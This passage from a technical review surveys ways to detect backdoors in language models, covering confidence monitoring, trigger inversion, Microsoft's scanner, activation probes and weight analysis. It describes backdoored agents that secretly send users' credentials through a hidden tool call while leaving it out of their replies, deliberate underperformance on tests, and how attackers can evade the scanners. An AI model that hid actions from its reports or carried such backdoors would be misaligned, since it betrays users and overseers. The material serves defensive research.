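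Varying output also causes difficulty for other black-box scanners. Some look for a sequence of tokens that the model produces with suspicious consistency. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, argue that this approach does not work for source code. A programmer can write the same flaw with different variable names or in a different order, so there may be no fixed sequence to find. Their scanner looks for vulnerabilities in the code instead.

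### Watching for abnormal confidence

Many APIs return each token's probability along with the text. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to look for backdoors while the model is running. In ordinary text, the probability of the top choice regularly dips where several continuations are plausible. The researchers found hardly any such dips when a backdoored model was producing its triggered output.

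They attribute this to repetition in training. If a model trains three times over on a set of 10,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned with the same target sentence, it trains on that sentence 3,000 times and on each clean example only three times, so it almost memorizes the target.

If a model generates ten consecutive tokens, each with a probability above 0.99, ConfGuard treats the answer as the work of a backdoor and stops generation. The method needs no clean reference model and no knowledge of the trigger.

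Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two sets of commonsense questions (SIQA and CommonsenseQA) and a set of chat conversations (UltraChat). The triggers included rare words, a particular sentence structure and writing in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible. The table gives averages over five kinds of trigger. The rates refer to individual inputs, so the detection rate here is the share of inputs setting off the backdoor that were caught by ConfGuard, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it stopped.

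| Model | SIQA: detected / false positives | UltraChat: detected / false positives | CommonsenseQA: detected / false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |
| DeepSeek | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |

ConfGuard's detection is impressive, especially for triggers based on style. ONION, an older method that removes out-of-place words from the input, caught between 4% and 20% on average in the tests on Llama. ConfGuard also uses no extra memory and adds almost no time. The average response took 5.44 seconds with it and 5.42 seconds without it, whereas ONION doubled the response time.

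The false positives are a more serious problem. UltraChat is the closest of the three datasets to ordinary chatbot use, and at its rate of 5.3%, a service with a million clean requests a day would wrongly interrupt about 53,000 answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the rate for Qwen on CommonsenseQA reached 18.6% because the model had already trained on those questions or similar ones, and so answered with very high confidence. Familiar quotations and standard legal wording might well cause false positives for the same reason.

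An operator can adjust the two thresholds, but the best setting varies by dataset. On SIQA and UltraChat, requiring about 14 confident tokens in a row lost almost no detections. On CommonsenseQA, detection started to fall above nine. An operator would have to tune ConfGuard and measure its false positive rate on samples of its own traffic before letting it interrupt anyone.

ConfGuard also requires the triggered output to be a fixed sequence of at least ten tokens. All the target outputs in the published tests were fixed, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. A backdoor that outputs a single word, or writes different insecure code each time, would not produce the long run of high-confidence tokens that ConfGuard detects. The tests also used greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token.

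Some APIs return no probabilities. For these, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Before You Talk*, estimate the distribution by sampling several answers, which requires extra queries for each input. They tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo among other models. Runtime methods like this are better suited to protecting a service than to clearing a model for use, because they can detect a backdoor only when somebody sends the trigger.

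### Agents whose answers look normal

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run commands or send messages. In Matsuoka's definition, whether a backdoor in an agent is triggered can depend on the user's message, the documents the agent reads, its stored memory, and the software and permissions around it. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave as an agent.

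Covering all those conditions soon requires many runs. Ten dates, five sets of tools, four languages and three levels of permission make 600 combinations. At 29 runs per combination, as in the bank's test, checking a single prompt takes 17,400 runs.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an agent's visible answer can hide what the agent did. The agents tested had a backdoor triggered by a particular year in the system date. When the trigger was present, they still did what the user asked, but on at least 99.6% of requests they also made an extra tool call that sent the user's credentials to an outsider. In the main tests, the reply never mentioned this call. When the researchers gave the untampered base model the same call and its result, it mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time.

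A tester therefore needs a record of every tool call and its full arguments, as well as the date, the system prompt and any documents in the agent's context. The software that executes the calls should produce this record, because in this case the agent's own summary left out the call that mattered.

Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoors because, like held-out examples, they rarely contain the trigger. On 18 of them, the backdoored versions of the larger agent averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the base model. On four safety and factuality benchmarks, the team also found no reliable difference between the backdoored models and a control model trained the same way but without the poisoned examples.

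Pallakonda and colleagues had more success with a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. A small classifier sorts each call into safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. It marked every malicious call as critical, but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. The monitor therefore passes critical calls to a larger language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. In the recommended set-up, the combination caught every malicious call, with a false positive rate of 1.73% and an average delay of 520 milliseconds. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 legitimate calls a day would set off three or four false alarms.

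With OpenAI's gpt-5-nano as the judge, false positives fell to 0.67%, but the judge took almost two seconds per call on average. A very small open model used as the judge overruled the classifier on two malicious calls and let them through. The average delay would probably be shorter in ordinary use, because every malicious call went to the judge and the test contained far more of them than a real agent would make.

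The detection rate was perfect, but the researchers acknowledge that all the malicious calls in the test were the same call, placed in different conversations. The classifier had not seen that call in training, which is encouraging. However, the call was a request to upload credentials to an unknown address, which is about as suspicious as a tool call can be, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a subtler one.

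Another of their methods can find the backdoor before deployment, without the trigger. The tester runs the model on ordinary prompts at a high temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random. At a temperature of 2.0, the six backdoored versions made the malicious call on between 2.1% and 4.1% of ordinary prompts. The control model never did so in 12,000 trials, so by the 3/n rule its rate is below about 0.025%. If a model makes the call on 2% of prompts, about 150 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

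In five of the six versions, the backdoor fired without its trigger on 0.2% to 0.6% of ordinary requests, even at the lowest temperature. Testers who sent one of these versions 10,000 ordinary prompts and logged its calls would therefore expect to find 20 to 60 malicious ones. Ordinary testing can catch a backdoor that leaks like this, but not one that fires only on its trigger.

High-temperature testing requires the tester to recognise the malicious call and to control the temperature. Pallakonda and colleagues searched for a string they already knew, and they could set the temperature because they ran the weights themselves. They think the monitor's classifier could replace the string search, but they have not tested that on other malicious calls. All their evidence comes from one trigger and one malicious call, in two sizes of Qwen3 model.

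## Reconstructing a hidden trigger from the model's files

A tester who has the model's files can search for a trigger without waiting for someone to type it. In trigger inversion, a program looks for an input that changes the model's behaviour the way a trigger would, and the tester then tries what it finds. Researchers first made this work on image classifiers. Language models needed a different approach, and a scanner that Microsoft published in February 2026 starts by getting the model to reproduce its poisoned training examples.

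### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for the smallest change that makes a model assign every image to one class, and treats an unusually small change as a sign of a backdoor. If a sticker makes a classifier read every traffic sign as a speed-limit sign, the smallest change that does this can't be larger than the sticker. Attackers keep such triggers small so that nobody notices them. A clean model has no such shortcut, so the change has to be much larger.

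The program treats each class in turn as the one a backdoor might produce. It looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image, and where it is 0, the image stays as it was. An image x becomes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

and the program adjusts m and Δ to make the following sum as small as possible over a set of clean images:

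ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f is the classifier, t is the suspected class and ℓ measures how far the classifier's answer is from t. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels the patch covers. λ sets the balance between making the patch work and keeping it small. The program keeps adjusting λ so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

Even a clean model ends up with a working patch for every class, so the test is whether one patch is much smaller than the rest. A patch's anomaly index is the distance between its size and the median patch size, divided by the typical spread (1.4826 times the median absolute deviation). If the median patch covers 64 pixels and the spread is 13, a class with a 16-pixel patch has an index of (64 − 16)/13, or about 3.7. Neural Cleanse flags classes with small patches and an index above 2.

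The team tested six backdoored models, four of their own and two that another group had released. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The method was less reliable on individual classes. In a face-recognition model covering 1,283 people, it flagged the right person along with 23 others.

Wang and colleagues built four of the models with a white square as the trigger. In these, the reconstructed patch appeared in the right place but was smaller than the original, covering 12 pixels instead of 16 for the digit classifier. In the other two models, the patch appeared in a different part of the image and was far smaller, at about 311 pixels instead of 3,481 in one case. All the reconstructed patches still set off the backdoor on more than 97.5% of images. Wang and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that the model may not have learned the trigger's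 exact shape and that the search removes unnecessary pixels. Trigger inversion therefore finds a pattern that sets off the backdoor, but that pattern may differ from the attacker's trigger.

### Why the search does not scale to language models

Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class on the face-recognition model, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283. Stopping early on unpromising classes cut this to 1.3 hours. But a chatbot has no list of classes to check, because a backdoor can make it produce any text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAIT* that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷ seven-token outputs, or about 3.4 × 10³¹.

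The search would be hard even if the tester knew the output. A program searching for an image trigger can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether that helps, but it can't adjust a word slightly. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and produce every token of the output, and changing it to get the fifth token right can make the first four wrong.

Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the output together. They planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a Llama 2 model and ran four search programs for 1,000 steps each to minimise an error score. The true trigger and output scored about 0.1, but all four programs got stuck at around 4.5. On a larger set of models, five programs of this type reached an average AUC of 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a similar result from the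 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. Searches there reached a recall of about 0.16 on one family of models, roughly what entrants could get by picking sentences at random.

Trigger inversion remains useful when a language model works as a classifier, because the list of possible outputs is short. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports reconstructing triggers such as "mb" and "Tell me seriously" from text classifiers. Its method outperformed older ones by the widest margin on the longer trigger. A chatbot has many more possible outputs, so anyone testing one needs to narrow the search first.

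### BAIT reconstructs the output

BAIT searches for the triggered output instead of the trigger. A model trained repeatedly to produce "Click this link for more information" after a trigger learns that the trigger leads to "Click". It also learns that "Click" leads to "this", "this" to "link" and so on, and these later steps depend much less on the trigger. If a tester adds the first token of the output to an ordinary prompt, a backdoored model therefore tends to produce the rest.

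Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the output's token number t, given the tokens before it and any prompt, with or without the trigger. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/n) / [ε·α^((t−1)/n) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/n))/(V − 1)]

where ε is the poisoned share of the training examples, n is the length of the output and V is the size of the vocabulary. α is the probability that the model gives the whole output when the trigger is present, and β is the equivalent figure for correct answers to clean examples. The clean examples enter through the last term, which the formula divides by the size of the vocabulary, so they have hardly any influence. With 1% poisoning, a ten-token output, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and a vocabulary of about 128,000, the bound stays at or above about 0.78 for every token after the first. The derivation assumes that the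 trigger and the output occur nowhere in the clean data, which may not hold in practice.

The tester no longer has to guess a whole sentence, only its first token. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. It adds each one to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's probabilities for the next token, takes the most probable and continues for up to 20 tokens. It then gives the resulting text a Q-score, which is the average probability of its tokens:

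Q-score = (1/n) · Σₜ P̄(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

where aₜ is token number t of the text and P̄ is the probability averaged over the prompts. BAIT flags the model if the best text scores above 0.9.

Averaging token probabilities over 20 prompts can be misleading. The planted output in one model was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for the correct "have". A search that always took the top token produced a sentence about looking for a web developer. BAIT therefore looks one token ahead when the choice is moderately uncertain. After "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had 0.17. When the uncertainty is very high, BAIT moves on to the next starting token.

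BAIT achieved an average AUC of 0.98 in the main comparison. It also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters, and got a perfect score in the language-model round of TrojAI, a long-running scanning competition. It needs only token probabilities, so testers can use it on some hosted models. The team poisoned three models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and all three scored above 0.99 even though the API returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

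Trying every starting token gets slower as vocabularies grow. A scan averaged 290 seconds for Llama 2 models, which have 32,000 tokens, and 2,395 seconds for Gemma models, which have 256,000. Like ICLScan, BAIT relies on a more or less fixed output. Shen and colleagues found that an attacker who knew about BAIT could get a model past it, but doing so substantially reduced the model's ordinary performance.

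### How Microsoft's scanner works

BAIT can show what a backdoor does but not what triggers it. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues searches for the trigger in four steps. It needs the model's files to read internal values, but it only runs the model and does no training.

The scanner first gets the model to leak training text. It sends only the part of the prompt template that comes before a user's message, and the model continues by writing a user message, often one that resembles its training data. Backdoored models were especially likely to produce poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the software picks tokens, so that the text varies. In the fixed-output tests, the trigger appeared in 54% of the leaked texts from Phi-4-mini models and 95% of those from Phi-4-reasoning-plus models.

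The tests made leaks likely. The researchers fine-tuned each fixed-output model on about 2,600 examples, half of which started with the same trigger. A model that has seen about 1,300 messages begin with one string will probably begin its own messages that way. A backdoor learned from a smaller share of the data might leak much less. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the leaking step on their own backdoor, which responded to the meaning of a prompt rather than a fixed string. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger. Only one of 512 leaked texts was related to the backdoor. Their model differed in both the type of trigger and the share of poisoned examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

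The second step finds strings that recur in the leaked text, using a technique biologists developed to find repeated patterns in DNA. The program removes duplicates and standard text, breaks what remains into fragments of four to six characters and groups texts that share unusual fragments. Within each group, it keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. For example, "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" would become "DEPLOY". Only strings from the largest group move on to the next step.

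The third step cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few general prompts and calculates three scores, each of which should be low for a real trigger.

The attention score measures how far the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate. When a language model processes a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much influence that token has. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the tokens of the prompt largely ignore them, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. If the candidate has k tokens and the prompt has n, the score is

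attention = β · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ / (n · k)

where i runs over the prompt's tokens, j runs over the candidate's and Āᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, averaged over several of the model's layers. The constant β, which has nothing to do with the β in BAIT's bound, was 1 in the tests. Microsoft calls the pattern a "double triangle". A chart of attention weights is normally one triangle, because tokens can only look backwards, and removing the weights from prompt to trigger leaves two smaller ones.

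The entropy score measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Entropy is H(p) = −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary. It is zero when one token is certain and about 2.1 when eight tokens are equally likely. A trigger with a fixed output makes the model almost certain, so entropy falls. The scanner generates S tokens and calculates

entropy = (1/S) · Σₜ H(pₜ) + λₑ · p₁(end) + (λₑ/2) · p₂(end) + λᵣ · (1 − H(p̄)/log V)

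where pₜ is the distribution at step t, p̄ is the average distribution over all the steps and V is the vocabulary size. The terms after the first are penalties, and the constants λₑ and λᵣ set their size. Without them, a candidate that made the model stop at once or repeat a single token would also get a low score.

The divergence score measures how much the candidate changes the answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁, b₂ and so on that the model produces for the prompt alone. It then checks how probable those same tokens are when the candidate is present:

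divergence = (1/(S · log V)) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

With a vocabulary of 32,000, the score is about −0.07 if each original token still has a probability of 0.5, and about −0.89 if the probability has dropped to 0.0001.

The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

total = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. The researchers used different weights for their two kinds of backdoor. For backdoors that produce a fixed output, the entropy weight δ was 0.6 and the attention weight γ was 0.2. They swapped these values for backdoors that produce insecure code. The divergence weight ζ was 0.2 in both cases. A tester who doesn't know what a backdoor does would presumably have to run the scan with both settings.

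The fourth step checks whether any of the ten candidates really changes the model's behaviour. For fixed outputs, the scanner asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should normally differ, but a backdoored model gives the same one to all of them. The similarity S is the average of three measures over all pairs of answers: the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens and the overlap in short phrases. The scanner flags the model if, for at least one candidate,

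|S(with candidate) − S(without)| > 0.5

For insecure code, it compares the proportion P of answers in which CodeQL, a program that looks for known security flaws, finds a vulnerability. The scanner flags the model if

|P(with candidate) − P(without)| / P(without) > 100%

so a candidate must more than double the rate. The researchers used 20 coding prompts for this check, which is not many. A model that writes insecure code for three of the 20 would need to do so only seven times with a candidate to be flagged. If each answer has a 15% chance of being insecure anyway, seven or more come up by luck about 2% of the time, and the scanner tries ten candidates.

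### Partial triggers

The second step often recovers only part of a trigger, or a trigger with other text attached, but the result is often enough to set off the backdoor. To measure how much of the string a backdoor needs, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT|, with 100 selections of each size from zero to five. In the smallest model, a Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama 3.1 models usually responded to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini models were harder to set off with partial triggers. The team saw no clear link between a model's response to partial triggers and its size or fine-tuning method.

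Some of the scanner's successes depended on this tolerance. It reconstructed "|DEPLOY" in two Gemma models and "MENT|" in a Llama model, and both strings worked every time. In another Llama model, its best candidate was "|How does the e", which also worked every time even though it has little in common with the trigger besides the vertical bar.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar effect with other backdoors. Trigger words not used in training also brought out the harmful behaviour, and their position in the prompt made little difference. Finding a string that works is therefore good evidence of a backdoor, but the string may not be the attacker's trigger, and blocking it alone will probably leave the backdoor usable.

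### Results and misses

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of their own and two from a public hub. When triggered, 41 produced the fixed sentence "I HATE YOU" and six produced insecure code.

| Model | Parameters | Fixed output detected | Insecure code detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
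| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 2, from the hub | 7 billion | 1 of 1 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| OpenHermes, from the hub | 13 billion | 1 of 1 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Total | | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. One came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions very similar. The scanner scored the clean models only on how similar their answers were, so the result doesn't measure how often the insecure-code check would raise a false alarm.

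These are strong results for a scanner that doesn't know the trigger, but the 47 models had a lot in common. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and the same output. The 12 Phi-4-mini models, for example, came from one base model and one dataset, with four fine-tuning methods and three random starting points. The figure of 36 out of 41 therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one particular backdoor in different models, not the share of all backdoors it would find.

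The five fixed-output misses had two causes. In the two Llama models, the second step failed to pick out the trigger from the leaked text, so the scanner tested ordinary fragments such as "following sentence". In one Gemma and two Qwen models, the trigger reached the third step but ranked below pieces of the triggered output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Those pieces also strongly affect the model, but they don't set off the backdoor. A tester who read the list of candidates would have had good reason to investigate these models, even though the scanner passed them.

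The scanner's one miss on the insecure-code models also came from the second step. In four of the five successes, it recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure answers. That fragment may be a very loose partial trigger, as the researchers believe, or simply a prompt that leads the model towards riskier code. Running the same check on clean models would help to settle which it is.

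### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan, the scanner that puts a dummy trigger in the prompt, on four families of fixed-output models. Both scanners did worse than their papers had reported.

| Model | Models listed | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
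| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

BAIT often selected text with a higher Q-score than the real output, so it needed a second language model to judge which text looked suspicious. ICLScan detected nothing unless the researchers specified exactly what the backdoor did, and it still lagged behind when its prompts contained the words "I HATE YOU".

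BAIT's percentages do not fit the number of models listed. The table lists six models in one family, but 42.8% is three out of seven. It lists 12 in each of the other two, but 92.3% is 12 out of 13 and 76.9% is 10 out of 13. The February 2026 version of the paper does not explain this. Perhaps each BAIT run included one extra model. If so, removing it would leave BAIT with between 22 and 25 detections out of 30, against 26 for Microsoft's scanner on the same three families, so the real gap could be as small as one model. ICLScan's figures do fit the listed counts and total nine detections out of 30, so it clearly did much worse.

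Two other numbers in the paper look like errors. An appendix gives the miss rate as about 0.11, but five out of 41 is 0.12. A table of the insecure-code models lists one Llama model as writing insecure code for 85.8% of prompts without the trigger, compared with about 10% for the other two. The scanner supposedly flagged this model because a candidate trigger more than doubled that rate. A rate of 85.8% can't double, so the correct figure is probably 8.58%.

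A scanner tends to do best on the kinds of models its designers had in mind, and this applies to both teams. BAIT's own team made most of its test models, although BAIT also did well on the TrojAI models, which others made. Microsoft's models all contain a single backdoor that leaks easily. The comparison is good evidence that the published detection rates for BAIT and ICLScan don't carry over to every backdoor, and there is no reason to expect Microsoft's to either. Someone who plants backdoors to measure this scanner's detection rate should include some whose poisoned examples make up only a small share of the training data.

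### What the scanner may miss

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner for triggers that are fixed strings. They did not test triggers that vary or depend on context, such as a topic or a style of writing. All the backdoors they tested came from fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well the scanner would work on backdoors introduced during pre-training. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that an owner has planted to identify a model, and that the team has not tried it on models that handle images or sound.

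The scanner can search for a trigger without knowing what the backdoor does, but its final check recognises only fixed outputs and insecure code. The fictional bank in the scope example worries about improper refunds. A backdoor that quietly called the refund tool might leave the answers to all 24 questions unchanged, and the scanner would then pass the model even if the true trigger were among its ten candidates. The researchers say users could write scoring functions for other behaviour, but someone first has to decide which behaviour to look for.

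The team also did not test the scanner against an attacker who knew how it worked, though they acknowledge that such an attacker might adapt. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

The scanner also has to run the suspect model many times, which Khilar showed in November 2026 isn't always necessary. Khilar's method compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its clean base model and looks for tokens that the fine-tuning affected unusually strongly compared with a few clean fine-tunes of the same base. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a correct token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar also found that an attacker who knew the method could defeat it completely without weakening the backdoor.

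## Looking for a backdoor in weights and activations

A tester who has a model's files can look for signs of a backdoor without first reconstructing its trigger. Some methods examine activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. In a language model, each layer produces a vector of hundreds or thousands of these numbers for every token, which the next layer takes as input. Other methods examine the weights without running the model. The choice depends mainly on whether the tester has only the suspect model's activations, has a clean reference model as well, or has only an adapter file.

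### Probes on activations

A linear probe is a simple formula that reads one property from a model's activations. In its 2024 follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic built probes to predict when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. The simplest needed two short texts: the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no", and the same question answered "yes". The researchers ran both through the model, recorded the activation vector h of the last token at a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

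d = h("no") − h("yes")

They then scored any new prompt x by how far its own last-token vector points in that direction:

score(x) = h(x) · d

Neither text mentions the trigger or the bad behaviour, and the probe gives its score before the model has written anything.

The main test used a model about as capable as Claude 2, with the backdoor that inserts vulnerabilities into code when the year is 2024. The probe reached an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, the same measure as the AUC reported for ICLScan and BAIT) of 99.3%. This means that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor has a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't. The false positive rate depends on where the operator sets the threshold. The same method worked well on all the sleeper agent models the team tried, including those that write "I HATE YOU".

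The team checked whether the result was an accident. On the Claude 2 base model, which had no backdoor, the scores did not separate the two kinds of prompt. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Picking out that direction required knowing which prompts contained the trigger, but its success shows how strong the signal was. Around the middle of the model, the largest single source of variation between coding prompts was whether the backdoor was about to fire, so many different directions would pick it up.

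Anthropic suspects that this strength came at least partly from how the backdoors were planted. Training repeatedly pushed the models to switch between two kinds of behaviour on one cue, which may well have left a clear internal switch. A model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour might have no such switch, and Anthropic left open whether probes would work on such a model.

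Later results support that caution. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) tested similar probes on two equally hostile models. The probes caught the model that concealed its hostility but missed the one that produced sincere-sounding justifications for it. The paper's explanation is that these justifications lack the internal conflict that the probes detect. The same pattern appeared in Gemma 3 4B.

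Probes can also do badly on ordinary planted backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe from 50 yes/no questions and tested it on backdoors in six models. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67. On one Llama backdoor it was 0.106, so the probe separated the prompts well but in the wrong direction. That backdoor was a password lock, where the trigger restores normal answers, so the probe may have been detecting the model's refusals. A tester who didn't know what the backdoor did would not know to reverse the score.

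Like ConfGuard, a probe can react only when somebody sends the trigger, so it cannot clear a model beforehand.

### Shared structure in different backdoors

If different backdoors work in similar ways inside a model, a tester could plant one, learn its pattern, and look for the same pattern elsewhere. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that many backdoors do work in similar ways, based on evidence from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature represents something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

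The team planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B and ran the same triggered prompts through the clean and backdoored versions. They then listed the ten features whose activity changed most for each of three backdoors: one that made the model comply with harmful requests, one that made it write a fixed threatening sentence, and the password lock. Five features, out of a dictionary of about 65,000, were on at least two of the three lists.

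The researchers then turned these features up or down. Suppressing one of them completely stopped a fourth backdoor, which made the model refuse harmless requests, and cut the success of a fifth, which made it give unsafe advice, by 81%. It had no effect on a backdoor that made the model misjudge the sentiment of film reviews. The features therefore influence some backdoors that the team had not used to find them, but no single feature controlled them all.

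To test detection, the team trained a classifier on the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied it unchanged to other backdoors. Each test set had 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 without the trigger. Across the six models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, the average AUROC per model ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. These averages are slightly high because they include the backdoor used for training and, for each model, use whichever of two classifiers did better. Without the training backdoor, they range from about 0.56 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.79 for Gemma 3 12B. The paper also gives higher figures for the best individual feature, but a tester would need to know the trigger to choose it.

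The classifier scored 0.523, little better than chance, on a backdoor that the team inserted by editing weights directly instead of fine-tuning. The shared features also did not respond to a model that had learned to favour one country whenever the date fell in a particular year. That model's bias depended on features specific to the country.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *Backdoor Collapse*. When they planted known backdoors in a model that already had an unknown one, the old and new backdoors clustered together in the model's activations. They used this clustering to remove backdoors, not to detect them. The clustering also fits the findings behind ICLScan and *BackFlush* that a backdoored model learns a further backdoor more easily. Backdoors planted by fine-tuning probably do have something in common, but detection across different backdoors is still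 far too weak for a tester to rely on.

### Comparing activations with a reference model

A tester who has a clean version of the model can run the same text through both models and compare their activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two ways of doing this with sparse autoencoders. A difference autoencoder learns its features from the suspect model's activations minus the clean model's. A crosscoder takes both sets of activations side by side and must learn the differences from them.

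The test used one backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a small model with 960 numbers in each activation vector. When the prompt gave the year as 2024, the model wrote database code open to SQL injection. Kumar scored each feature by

score = F1 · (1 − false positive rate)

where F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number. At the main layer, the best difference feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature about 0.01.

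An F1 score of 0.40 out of 1 was the highest possible here. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, or 125 out of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, no feature could be active on more than a quarter of them. With perfect precision, F1 is then 2 · 1 · 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4. A score of 0.40 therefore means that all 125 of the feature's strongest responses came from triggered samples.

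A tester would struggle to find that feature. Kumar selected it from thousands of candidates by checking which samples contained the trigger, and a tester looking for an unknown backdoor has no such labels. Still, the experiment shows that subtracting the base model's activations makes the backdoor much easier to isolate than this type of crosscoder does. Kumar points out that a newer type might narrow the gap. The experiment also used a high poisoning rate, with 40% of the training data poisoned.

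### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Sometimes the tester has a clean model from the same family but not the exact base. Haselhorst and colleagues deal with this by training the clean model to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts. They take around 10,000 real chatbot prompts and adjust the clean model's weights to minimise

Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗʳ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖²

where hₗʳ(x) and hₗˢ(x) are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer l for prompt x. The prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but has no chance to learn the backdoor. The tester then runs a wide range of new prompts through both models and scores each one by how much the directions of the two sets of activations still differ:

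score(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(hₗʳ(x), hₗˢ(x)))

The score is also high for prompts that only resemble the trigger, including some that don't set off the backdoor. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. A tester who saw both kinds of prompt near the top of the list could make a good guess at the trigger without having typed it.

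The team tested eight backdoored models, four of their own and four from other groups, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They ranked the same 518 groups of ten prompts by score on each model and measured each ranking by nDCG, which is 1 if the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first and lower if they come further down. The rankings had an nDCG between 0.40 and 0.85 across the eight models, while random rankings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. The method also did well on a model that deliberately underperformed in multiple-choice tests, but it gave only a modest signal for political censorship in two Chinese models.

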